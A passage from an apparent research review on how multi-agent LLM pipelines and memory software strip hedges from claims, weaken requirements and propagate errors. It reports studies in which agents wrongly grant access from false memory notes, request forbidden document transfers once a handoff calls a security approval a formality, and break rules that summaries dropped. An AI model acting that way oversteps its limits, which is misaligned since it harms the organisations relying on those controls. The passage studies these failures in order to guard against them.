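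Mem0 has since simplified the second phase. According to Mem0's *Add Memory*, the software now adds new memories without automatically overwriting or deleting old ones. Developers can also set an expiry date or store the original messages. LangMem, a similar product from LangChain, still updates old memories. According to LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, it looks up similar memories, has a model extract new information and then applies the changes.

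Many of these rewrites are harmless. In LangChain's example, "I prefer dark mode in all my apps" becomes "User prefers dark mode for all applications". But in an example from Mem0's documentation, "Let's use Postgres for this project" (Postgres is a database program) becomes "Project decision: use Postgres". The note records a decision, though the original could be one person's suggestion. The note may be right if the rest of the team had agreed, but a later reader can't tell whether they had.

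### What the software writes

Kwon gave Mem0 and LangMem five versions of a passing remark that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. One version came just after a complaint about a broken coffee machine. Both products turned all five into lasting records. Mem0 stored the coffee-machine version as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which omits the speaker and the casual phrasing. A third store, which saved each message word for word, kept both. Kwon also ran Mem0 with four different models extracting the facts, and each stored at least four of the five remarks as confident statements.

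This evidence about hedges is weaker than it first appears, because all five remarks that Kwon calls hedged assert the promotion outright, and one begins "Just confirming". The products mostly left out the context, which was that a user had mentioned the promotion in passing. A reader would want to know that, but the remarks contained no hedging word, such as "may", for the products to delete.

A smaller test of Zep, which stores facts as a network of linked people and things, did use real hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in twelve cases, but it turned "rumor has it" into one in eleven cases. It also removed the source from all twelve claims that had one. Zep kept the original messages, so an agent could still have found the missing words by checking them.

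Kwon's later paper, *Explicit, Not Longer*, cites an analysis in which 55% of memory notes based on conversational hearsay no longer showed how well supported the claim was, compared with 7% of notes based on business email. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) finds that ordinary summaries and memory notes often drop an "unverified" mark, and that later reviewers then trust the claim more.

Plans are also easy to overstate. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) tested memory systems on conversations in which a user mentions a possible change, such as switching to a different grocery store. Across 147 conversations, Mem0 presented 35.2% of unresolved plans as the user's current situation. Graphiti, from the makers of Zep, did so for 27.3%. Mem0 still answered 78.9% of the questions at the end of the conversations correctly, partly because some users had by then confirmed or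 dropped their plans, so a test that checks only the final answers would miss most of the problem.

If a user is only thinking of moving to Seattle and an agent records it as their home city, the agent has changed the claim, so this isn't laundering in the strict sense. Putting "may" back would give "may live in Seattle", which the user never suggested.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the instructions to the extracting model matter a great deal. They ran GPT-5.5 with two prompts on 40 plans that never came true during the conversation. When told to record stated values directly, the model stored 87.5% of the plans as current facts while they were still open. When told to record plans as plans, it stored 2.5% that way. Changing the prompt might therefore have made a large difference in Kwon's test, where changing the model made little. The cautious prompt worked less well when a plan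 sounded more settled, for instance because it had a date.

Models wrote these conversations. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, instead examined 400 unedited notes that memory software had made from two public collections of long conversations. About half the notes lacked enough support in the passages they cited. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those, but 17% to 21% of all the notes remained unsupported. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, but the note recorded that she was "actively building" it.

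Liu and Zhao also followed notes through repeated rewriting. At first extraction, 15.8% of a Gemma model's notes had changed whether an event was described as planned, uncertain or real, and by the fourth round 78.1% had. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. These figures include changes in both directions, and each round covered a different set of notes, so they don't measure how much harm one more rewrite does. But they rise far more steeply than in the chains Belem and colleagues tested, perhaps because memory software merges several notes while a paraphrase starts from one sentence.

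### What the next agent acts on

In the access task described earlier, Kwon skipped the memory software and wrote the false notes about Alice by hand. The agent could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it by passing the decision to someone else. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the agent wrongly granted access.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
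|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no source | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, "a user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, from the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% comes from Kwon's choice of requests and doesn't measure how easily the models are misled. It would have been lower if more of the requests had been ones an ordinary user could make, so the useful comparison is between rows.

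Naming a source made almost no difference, except that Haiku was more careful with a claim from a user. An agent can reasonably trust an official record when it has nothing else to go on, but giving an unnamed user's statement the same weight is harder to defend. If this result holds more widely, a memory product that keeps "a user said" but otherwise states the claim flatly will do little to make later agents careful, though the attribution would still help an engineer trace a mistake.

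Most hedges made the agents more careful, but "reportedly" had little effect. To find out why, Kwon looked at the reasons three of the models gave for granting access despite it. GPT-4o mini and Llama didn't address the hedge in any of their 19 grants. Sonnet addressed it in 18 of its 19. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but they suggest that some models overlook the word and others register it but don't give it enough weight to deny access. In a further test, the more capable GPT-5.4 wrongly granted access in only 5% of cases on average across three hearsay phrasings, including "reportedly".

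The effect of a hedge also depends on which model reads it. In another set of requests, "I heard" reduced Sonnet's wrong grants to zero but left Llama's at 85%, the same rate as for a flat claim. A store that preserves a user's exact words may therefore be safe with one model and unsafe after the developer switches to another.

Kwon also reversed the error, so that a flat note described a real administrator as an ordinary viewer. All three models tested then refused every legitimate request, which shows that the agents weren't simply inclined to grant access.

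Kwon repeated the comparison with an agent that approves expenses, using a note that overstated the remaining budget. The named source again made no difference, but "probably" worked less well than before. GPT-4o mini and Qwen approved as many unaffordable expenses with it as they did when the note stated the figure without hedging. This may be because "probably around" a certain sum still gives the agent a number to calculate with, whereas "probably an admin" leaves a yes-or-no question open.

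Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, let agents write their own notes. In each of 1,600 tasks, a user put forward a view in one chat, and the agent then answered three neutral questions in a new chat, where it could see only any notes it had saved. In one task, a user insisted that discarding belongings is never right and called this method "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved the preference, and when someone later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, it recommended cataloguing every item under that method.

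Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The notes may not explain the whole difference, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is probably more likely both to save it and to reach the same view again.

In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did. Agents saved the claim in only about 40% of runs, so if both figures cover all runs, nearly every saved note did this. The standard for this was fairly loose, since it counted any note that presented the claim as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure.

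Newer models relied on the claim much less often. By Mao and colleagues' measure, GPT-5.5 relied on it in 71% of runs in one framework and 53% in the other, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6 Sol. But a saved note still more than doubled the rate among the newer models.

### Warning labels and instructions to distrust

A developer who can't stop the software from writing flat notes might attach a warning to them. Kwon tested two kinds of warning in the budget task. One was an "unverified" label stating that the figure "was never reconciled". The other was a distrust instruction, which told the agent that the figure was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it.

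The table shows how often the agents wrongly approved an expense because of a wrong note. The last two columns, from the access task, show how often the same warnings made agents escalate when the note was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Wrong approvals: flat note | Wrong approvals: "unverified" | Wrong approvals: distrust | Correct notes escalated: "unverified" | Correct notes escalated: distrust |
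|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 6 | 0 | 42 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 19 | 0 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66 | 34 | 6 | 19 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66 | 66 | 0 | 14 | 100 |

The label worked well for Sonnet and not at all for GPT-4o mini. The distrust instruction looks much better in the other columns, but the last column shows that it also made agents escalate when the note was correct. The note was their only information about Alice's clearance, so telling them to escalate anything that depended on it meant escalating everything. With flat notes and no warning, the agents escalated none of the cases where the note was correct.

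Better wording could not have fixed this, because an agent that sees "unverified" beside both a correct figure and a wrong one cannot tell which is which. A warning can therefore reduce wrong approvals only by sending more sound decisions to a person. If nine notes in ten are correct, escalating everything means someone reviews 90 good decisions to catch ten bad ones. That might be worthwhile before an agent deletes a database, but is probably too much for routine expenses.

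The position of a warning may also matter. In the other budget test, GPT-4o mini approved no unaffordable expenses when the note itself described the figure as recorded but never reconciled. Kwon suggests that agents ignore a warning beside a flat statement but respond when the statement itself is tentative. The two tests used different requests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Changing what the software stores

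Developers can also change the note itself. Kwon told the extracting model to keep any hedge or attribution and never to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. When the user's claim was hearsay, the agent's wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, while escalations rose from 35% to 70%. The notes still recorded statements that users had made with good authority without hedges, and the agent acted on them without escalating. This is more selective than a blanket warning because the note's wording depends on what the user said. The test was small, and the model still dropped some hedges.

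Another approach is to leave a tentative claim out of the main store until something confirms it. Sharma and colleagues built a gate that holds each plan separately, then stores or discards it when the user reports what happened. With the prompt that recorded stated values directly, the gate cut the share of plans wrongly stored as facts from 87.5% to zero in the 40-plan test. In the 147 conversations, which were harder, it cut the share from 23.9% to 3.4% by the end of each conversation.

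The gate did worse when users confirmed a plan only indirectly, for example by mentioning an activity as something they already did. In this test, the software answered 13 of 20 questions correctly with the gate and 19 without it. The ungated software had stored the plans too early, but they all came true. Many plans also never reached the gate, because the software couldn't match them to anything in the user's profile. It recorded a user's remark about perhaps trying a new messenger bag as "conditional_bag_interest", which matched nothing, although the profile had an entry for the user's main work bag.

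A third option is to have a model check each note against the conversation before saving it. In Liu and Zhao's tests, the checking models accepted between 59% and 90% of unsupported notes, depending on the model and on how much of the conversation it saw. Checking more details could also lead a model to reject valid notes. When Liu and Zhao added four more true details to verify, without changing the notes, the share of valid notes Gemma accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

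Repairing notes afterwards also has a limited effect. In Mao and colleagues' test with the model MiniMax-M3, editing the saved note reduced later reliance on the claim from 36.3% to 30.3% in one framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. Editing the note still worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked best, reducing reliance to the level of runs with no saved note.

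Keeping the original words avoids some of these problems. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) finds that memory systems handle misinformation better when they keep raw or well-attributed evidence, while those that extract, merge or rewrite aggressively often make it unclear where a claim came from. That comparison used only 56 questions about misinformation.

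### Notes that go out of date

Even an accurate note can mislead an agent once the facts change. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions Alice's promotion to administrator before the talk moves to other subjects. In some, a later message in the same session reported that she had lost the role. Both Mem0 and LangMem recorded the change, and the agent wrongly granted no requests in 16 decisions. In the others, she lost the role but nobody mentioned it in that session. Both products kept the note of her promotion, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's.

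Kwon treats this as the same failure as laundering, but here a note can become overconfident without any change in its wording, because the confidence it warrants falls over time. Preserving hedges wouldn't help if the original speaker was rightly sure.

A date would help, if the reader uses it. Kwon writes that the stored fact has no trace of its age, but Mem0's version did give the approximate date of the promotion. LangMem's version dated it "last week", which becomes more misleading the longer the note is stored. An expiry date, which Mem0 offers, would eventually hide the note from searches, but someone would have to guess how long Alice would keep the role. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that long-term memory systems often provide limited support for tracing where an item came from or checking whether it is still valid.

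### A second source

The staff directory was the most effective remedy in Kwon's tests. Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama each made 30 decisions with a wrong note and a correct directory, and got every one right without escalating any. The prompt told them to check the note against the directory, though flat notes without a warning did no harm either.

A directory works where a label fails because it matches a correct note and contradicts a wrong one, so the agent no longer has to treat both notes alike.

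Kwon made the test easy, however, because the directory was always right and the prompt called it authoritative, so the agents didn't have to work out which source to believe. They might have followed a wrong directory just as readily, given how they treated notes that cited a "system of record". Another memory note from the same conversation would not count as a second source.

If a reliable directory exists, the simplest design may be to keep clearances out of memory and have the agent look them up each time. That won't work for a diagnosis, because no directory lists the cause of an outage that nobody has investigated. In the outage example, the closest thing to a second source is the database logs that the first agent never opened. To check them, the repair agent would need access to them and a note that still mentioned them.

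## Following errors and requirements through whole pipelines

Agents in a working pipeline reword and store claims, but they also calculate from what they receive, explain it and act on it. A few studies follow an item through a whole pipeline, but the items are mostly false facts or firm requirements, so these studies test confidence laundering only indirectly. They do show where a check can catch an unsupported statement.

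### From a wrong number to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline that writes financial reports. It has four agents:

1. A researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings.
2. An analyst calculates growth rates and ratios from the researcher's text.
3. A writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
4. A reviewer checks that the report is consistent with itself.

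Each agent after the first sees only the previous agent's text. The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions with known answers about company filings. After the researcher agent answered each question, a program changed two or three numbers in its text, for a total of 346 changes. The program changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

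In their main example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, and the altered text gave $71.2 billion. From this the analyst calculated a rise of 8.3% on the year before. The writer reported "significant cost headwinds" and put them down to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer, which had no filings to consult, approved the report as soundly reasoned. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a starting point of about $65.7 billion, so by the analyst's own comparison the true figure would have been a fall of about 4%. (The example may be partly illustrative, since it changes the cost by only 12.8%, less than the stated minimum.)

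Most of this isn't confidence laundering. The altered figure never had a hedge to lose, and the growth rate and the supply chain story are new claims. The reviewer's approval comes closest, because it raises the report's standing even though the reviewer had looked at no evidence.

### Whether errors become harder to find

Singh and Pawar used two detectors to look for the errors in all four agents' texts. One was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings. The other was a program that compared numbers with the known answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's text before the changes.

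| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper concludes that the pipeline itself makes errors invisible, and that the two detectors together could find every error at the first stage. The second claim conflicts with the 97.7% in the table. The results show instead that at least one detector caught each error at one or more of the four stages.

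Some of the decline probably occurred because later agents left out some of the errors. The percentages appear to cover all 346 errors, including any that were left out, and a judge can't flag a number that is no longer there. In a later run without checks, which used a different model, the wrong number was still present in 92.2% of the analyst's texts, 65.9% of the writer's and 60.7% of the final reports. If errors dropped out at a similar rate in the first experiment, GPT-4o may have been no worse at finding the ones that remained.

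An error can also do harm after the wrong number has been dropped. The pair seem to count an error as surviving only if the text still contains the wrong number, give or take 2%. A report that omitted "$71.2 billion" but kept the 8.3% rise would then count as free of the error.

A better judge helps only up to a point. Four other models tried to find the errors in the researcher's text, and their success rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They were much better at spotting altered percentages (71% to 98%) than altered dollar amounts (49% to 86%), because a wrong cost for a company as large as Boeing can look reasonable. Newer models may well do better, but to tell a plausible wrong number from the right one, a judge needs either the filing or a memory of the figure from training.

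### Gates at every handoff

The third experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents and compared three arrangements: no checks, a check after the last agent, and a gate at every handoff. A gate checks an agent's output before the next agent uses it. These gates compared each number with reference values and attached a correction to any that didn't match.

| | No checks | Final check only | Gate at every handoff |
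|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Report quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar write, "When you verify matters more than whether you verify". They describe the position of the check as the only difference between the last two columns, but the columns also differ in whether errors could be corrected. The final check could only detect errors, since no agent came after it to correct them.

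The final check changed nothing, so the first two columns come from pipelines that worked in the same way. The gaps between 60.7% and 58.4%, and between 4.16 and 4.44 in quality, must be ordinary variation between runs. The quality score with gates, 3.93, is 0.51 below one of these scores but only 0.23 below the other, so it is very uncertain how much the gates lower quality. The quality judge also didn't have the true figures, so it couldn't reward a report for getting them right.

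Missing numbers explain some of the loss of quality, though. The gates caught 266 errors, but in 87 cases the wrong number disappeared and the next agent failed to put in the right one, leaving the report incomplete. Only one of the gates' 266 rejections was wrong.

A fairer test of timing would give the final check the same reference values and let it send the report back for correction. In the first experiment, the comparison program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text, so a final check would have many errors it could detect. That result counts against the pair's explanation that late checks fail because the information needed to verify a claim no longer exists by then.

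Early checks have an advantage that doesn't depend on this experiment. If a final check replaced $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion, the 8.3% and the supply chain story would remain until someone traced everything that followed from the wrong figure. A check before the analyst would prevent those later errors.

It is harder to decide what the gate should compare a claim with. A company that has the filings can check a report's numbers against them automatically. The outage example has no such reference, but a gate could compare the log-reading agent's sentence with the log entries it cites, or stop the pipeline until an agent had opened the database logs. Singh and Pawar didn't test the approach in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, where handoffs carry structured records of where a claim came from.

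### What the second and third gates added

The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. To predict how many errors would get past all three, Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that each one missed:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

Like Laplace's formula for chains of witnesses, this assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at the next more likely. But the three gates together missed 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the prediction. The first gate missed about 85 errors, and the other two gates caught only about five of those. If the misses had been independent, the other two gates would have caught about 48.

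All three gates ran the same program, so they had the same blind spots. It could fail to match "71200" with "$71.2B", for instance.

The third gate's 10.7% is also misleading. Only 24.6% of the errors were left in the gated pipeline when the writer finished, so the gate could not have caught more than that. Most of the 89.3% that the formula counts as escapes were already gone by then.

Based on these rates, the pair advise developers to start with the first gate and suggest that the third isn't worth its cost. The second gate may be more useful than its roughly five new discoveries suggest. After the first gate, the analyst's text still contained 70.2% of the errors, compared with 92.2% without gates. The drop was larger one step later, in the writer's text, which contained 24.6% of the errors, compared with 65.9% without gates. Perhaps agents often ignored the first correction and followed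 the second. Testing this would require running the pipeline with only the first gate.

Timing can cause a different problem when agents exchange answers in a loop. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models such a loop mathematically, with some agents checking the others and pulling them back towards the truth. Strong corrections that arrive late can make the group's beliefs unstable, much as a person overcorrects a shower whose temperature responds slowly. The paper's tests on factual questions were inconclusive, and a one-way pipeline has no such loop.

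### Chains in which errors fade

Singh and Pawar expect a longer pipeline without gates to keep more than 60.7% of its errors. Their own figures suggest it would keep fewer, because the share of errors that survived fell at every stage, even when nothing corrected them.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also report that errors fade. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could use its own knowledge to correct a mistake. The financial analyst had little chance to do this.

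The team split every answer into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The score combines the claims' similarity to reference facts with a language model's judgment of how well supported they are. The team measured factual accuracy separately.

| Chain | Hallucination score: first agent | Hallucination score: last agent | Accuracy: first agent | Accuracy: last agent |
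|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Jamshidi and colleagues explain why answers became less accurate as hallucinations decreased by following individual claims from one agent to the next. In 35.2% of cases the next agent corrected a false claim, in 19.4% it made one less wrong, and in 11.4% it deleted one. In another 3.8% it spoiled or removed a claim that had been right. An answer with fewer claims has fewer chances for error, but it may also leave out true information.

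The main results can't separate the effect of the chain from the effect of the models. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score (0.418) equals the average for all first agents, and Llama 3 70B's (0.272) equals the average for third agents. GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and Llama third. If so, scores might fall from the first agent to the third only because Llama's answers score lower wherever it is in the chain.

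A further test varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two. With GPT-5.3 last, the final hallucination scores were 0.326 and 0.338, well below its 0.418 when it went first, so seeing earlier answers probably does reduce hallucination. Accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791, practically the same as when GPT-5.3 went first. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from ending with Llama, not from the length of the chain.

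The team also tested a single agent that could retrieve documents before answering. In the main comparison, it was more accurate (0.815) than a single agent without documents (0.792) or the three-agent chain (0.769), but its hallucination score, 0.352, was worse than the chain's.

A companion study, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), found the opposite. Six networked agents answered 1,317 questions, reading one another's answers over five rounds. Without a defence, hallucination grew by a factor of 1.34, and by 1.45 in networks where a few agents had most of the connections. A defence that checked claims against outside sources and isolated unreliable agents reduced the factor to 1.08. An agent can get its own claim back from others and mistake it for agreement, as the radar stations did with their shared readings.

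The two studies used different questions and measures, so the contrast is loose, but it still gives reason to doubt any general rule that errors grow or fade as agents pass them on. Neither study compared how certain the answers sounded. A chain could remove many false claims and still overstate the certainty of those it kept.

### Requirements that turn into advice

Pipelines also pass on requirements, such as a rule that some approval must come before an action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested whether these requirements stay mandatory when passed on. In one of their invented office tasks, an agent has to send a document to an outside company before a deadline, but sending it requires a security review that hasn't happened. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. In the handoff, the approval is then described as a formality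 that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the last agent, which can't see the company's policy, asks to send the document.

The last agent in this example knew that the approval was missing. It no longer treated this as a reason to stop.

The team ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations, and the reviewing agent had identified the requirement correctly in every one. They varied only what happened at the handoff. The table shows some of the results.

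| What happened at the handoff | Requirement weakened or lost | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortened, but with fixed fields for the key facts | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

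These figures don't show how often ordinary handoffs weaken a requirement, because the team chose conditions likely to weaken it. In the multi-hop conditions, a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs. The last agent also had instructions to obey an explicit stop but proceed despite caveats, so if it went ahead after a handoff had turned the requirement into a caveat, it was partly following those instructions.

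Models differed widely in how often they weakened the requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 70.4% of episodes, averaged over all conditions. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 did so in 2.9% of episodes without step-by-step reasoning and 17.6% with it.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them weakened. Before the repair, they gave each handoff to two versions of the last agent, which requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. When they restored the order to stop, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative, the rate fell to zero.

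A related test added these items one at a time to newly written handoffs. With none added, agents requested the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Stating only the missing condition reduced this to 73.4%, while stating only that the work must stop reduced it to zero. The agent's instructions made some such difference almost certain, but the result still shows that a handoff can describe a problem fully without saying what the next agent should do about it.

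The team also left the damaged handoffs as they were and told the last agent to check for authorisation. Forbidden requests fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still defective. A test of only the final action would have passed this pipeline. Another agent that later read the same handoff without that instruction would be no better protected than before.

### Requirements lost in ordinary summaries

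Requirements seem to get lost even when nobody sets out to weaken them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what coding agents lose when their software summarises a session to free up room. In records of real users' sessions, the summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

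In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

Much of this loss would not show up in a test of the finished work. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can reread its files to recover what it was building, but a rule often exists only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context windows, more frequent summarising made no measurable difference to task scores.

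A missing rule does change what agents do. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break the rule. None did so while the rule was still in view. After an ordinary summary, they broke it in 30% of cases. On five of the models, violations occurred in 0% of cases when the summary had kept the rule and 38% when it had dropped it. In a more direct test with GLM-5.1, deleting the rule from a summary led to violations in 60% of cases, and putting it back into the same summary stopped them all.

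Most of these are cases of omission, unlike the approval that became a formality. An agent that has lost a rule entirely has no information that would prompt it to ask.

### Added certainty or lost status

Guesses tend to gain force in handoffs, as when "may" becomes "is", but requirements often lose it. Both changes could happen because a handoff keeps what a statement is about but loses its status as a guess, a plan, an order or somebody's opinion.

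Without those marks, a statement reads like an ordinary fact, so a guess seems more certain than it is and a requirement no longer seems binding. For example, "approval is missing" only describes a situation unless something adds that the work must wait. The same explanation fits the memory products that recorded a user's plans as the user's current situation, and the retold forecasts in which weak predictions gained credibility and strong ones lost it. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the version that affects safety rules, in which a rule loses its practical force as agents pass work along.

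Lost status doesn't explain every case. The handoff that called an approval a formality dropped the correct label and also supplied a false one. The Boeing figure had no label to lose, yet it gained the reviewer's approval. Models also sometimes make a flat scientific finding more tentative, as GPT-5.4 did in its news rewrites, whereas losing a label should leave a flat statement unchanged. Still, loss of status seems to be the more general failure, with confidence laundering as the form it takes when the statement is a guess.

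This affects how checks should be designed, because an instruction to preserve certainty may not protect a rule from being lost. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) proposes sorting stored statements into five types, each with its own tolerance for distortion. Software must keep every constraint, such as a ban on prescribing certain drugs. It must keep procedures precise enough to carry out and beliefs close to their original meaning, but it can merge preferences and discard past events.

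The scheme protects rules well but has no type for guesses. It defines a belief as a factual assertion that the system treats as true, so "may have been caused by the configuration change" would probably be classed as a belief, and that classification could itself lead the system to treat the guess as fact. A sixth type for unconfirmed claims would avoid this.

None of these studies sent a guess and a requirement through the same handoffs, which would be the most direct way to test whether both get distorted for the same reason. In the outage example, suppose the log-reading agent had also written "do not revert anything until the database team has looked". A memory note might then read "Cause: configuration change. Database team informed." This note states the guess as fact and omits the instruction to wait, and both mistakes give the repair agent more reason to act immediately. A check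 that looked only for missing hedges would find the first mistake but miss the second.

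## Keeping sources and support status attached to a claim

A guess is less likely to be passed on as fact if the software stores its support status separately from its wording. A claim record keeps the text of the claim in one field and its support status, source, evidence and history in others, so an agent can shorten the text without changing the other fields.

The table shows a record for the outage example after each step. In this version, the repair agent reads the database logs before changing anything.

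| After | Claim text | Support status | Source | Evidence | Added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent | "The 14:02 configuration change may have caused the outage" | Inferred | Log-reading agent | Application logs and change list; database logs not read | Claim written |
| Summarising agent | "Configuration change may have caused outage" | Inferred | Log-reading agent | Unchanged | Text shortened; no new evidence |
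| Memory store | "Possible cause: configuration change" | Inferred | Log-reading agent | Unchanged | Text shortened; no new evidence |
| Repair agent | "Probable cause: configuration change" | Inferred | Log-reading agent and repair agent | Database logs now read; no fault found | New evidence; "possible" changed to "probable" |

The claim becomes more certain only in the last row, and the history records why. If the memory store had written "Cause: configuration change", a program could have flagged the note, because that step would have strengthened the wording without adding evidence. The status stays "inferred" because ruling out one other cause doesn't confirm this one.

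The source field also helps prevent double counting. If three agents' reports all rely on one note, their records all list it, so the repair agent can count the note once.

An instruction such as "do not revert anything until the database team has looked" isn't a claim, so it needs its own record, which no agent may shorten.

### Existing formats

W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, uses three basic classes to describe where data came from. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or program responsible. Standard links such as "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from" connect them.

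In the outage example, PROV would link the memory note to the summary, the summary to the log-reading agent's sentence, and that sentence to the logs, so an engineer could trace the note back to its source. But the links would be the same whether the summarising agent kept "may" or deleted it, and they don't show how well the evidence supports the claim. Developers can extend the standard with a field that records the level of support.

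A nanopublication packages a single claim, usually a scientific one, in three parts: the assertion, its provenance, and information about who published the package and when. This separation would suit memory software, because rewriting a note changes who wrote the latest version but not what evidence the claim rests on. However, the assertion is normally a bare machine-readable statement, such as "configuration change, caused, outage", so a program that reads only that part can't tell when the claim is a guess.

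In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the W3C PROV provenance standard to AI agents. Their software records each tool call, any model call behind it, the prompt, the response and the model's settings. They apply it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the results of several ways to control the printer, and an agent running GPT-4o picks one. Each choice influences the next, so a bad one can spoil later layers. A researcher can query the records to find where an error began and which later decisions it affected. The team calls this evaluation preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

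When a tool relies on a model call, the software connects the two with one of these links, "was informed by". A later agent could use the link to find out that a "risk expert" tool is really a language model and that it returned an opinion, not an observation.

However, most of the record describes what ran, not how well each claim is supported. *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that a single answer can contain one claim that the evidence supports, another that goes beyond its source and a third that a tool result contradicts. The survey calls it an open problem to trace individual claims reliably through long runs in which agents paraphrase, summarise and store them.

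### What agent protocols provide

Agents from different companies can exchange claim records only if they agree on a format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on programs called servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, lets a server annotate the content it returns with the intended audience, a priority and the time of the last change. It has no standard annotation for source or confidence. The draft on the MCP site in early December 2026 lists the same three annotations.

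Priority is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how important the content is. A model could easily misread a priority of 0.9 as 90% confidence.

A developer can still send a claim record over MCP, because a server may define its own structured output. A log-reading tool could return fields called "support_status" and "not_checked", and the receiving software should check that the result matches the format the server defined. This check can't show that the status is correct. A model would also have to interpret fields that another company defined.

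MCP also allows extra metadata, but Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post about labels on tools, warns that off-the-shelf software won't read a key it doesn't recognize. Developers already use this metadata to carry trace identifiers, which link one call to another. These help an engineer reconstruct what happened but don't show whether a result was a guess. Servers should also put their name on every result, but the official MCP Python toolkit describes that name as "self-reported and unverified" and restricts it to display, logging and debugging.

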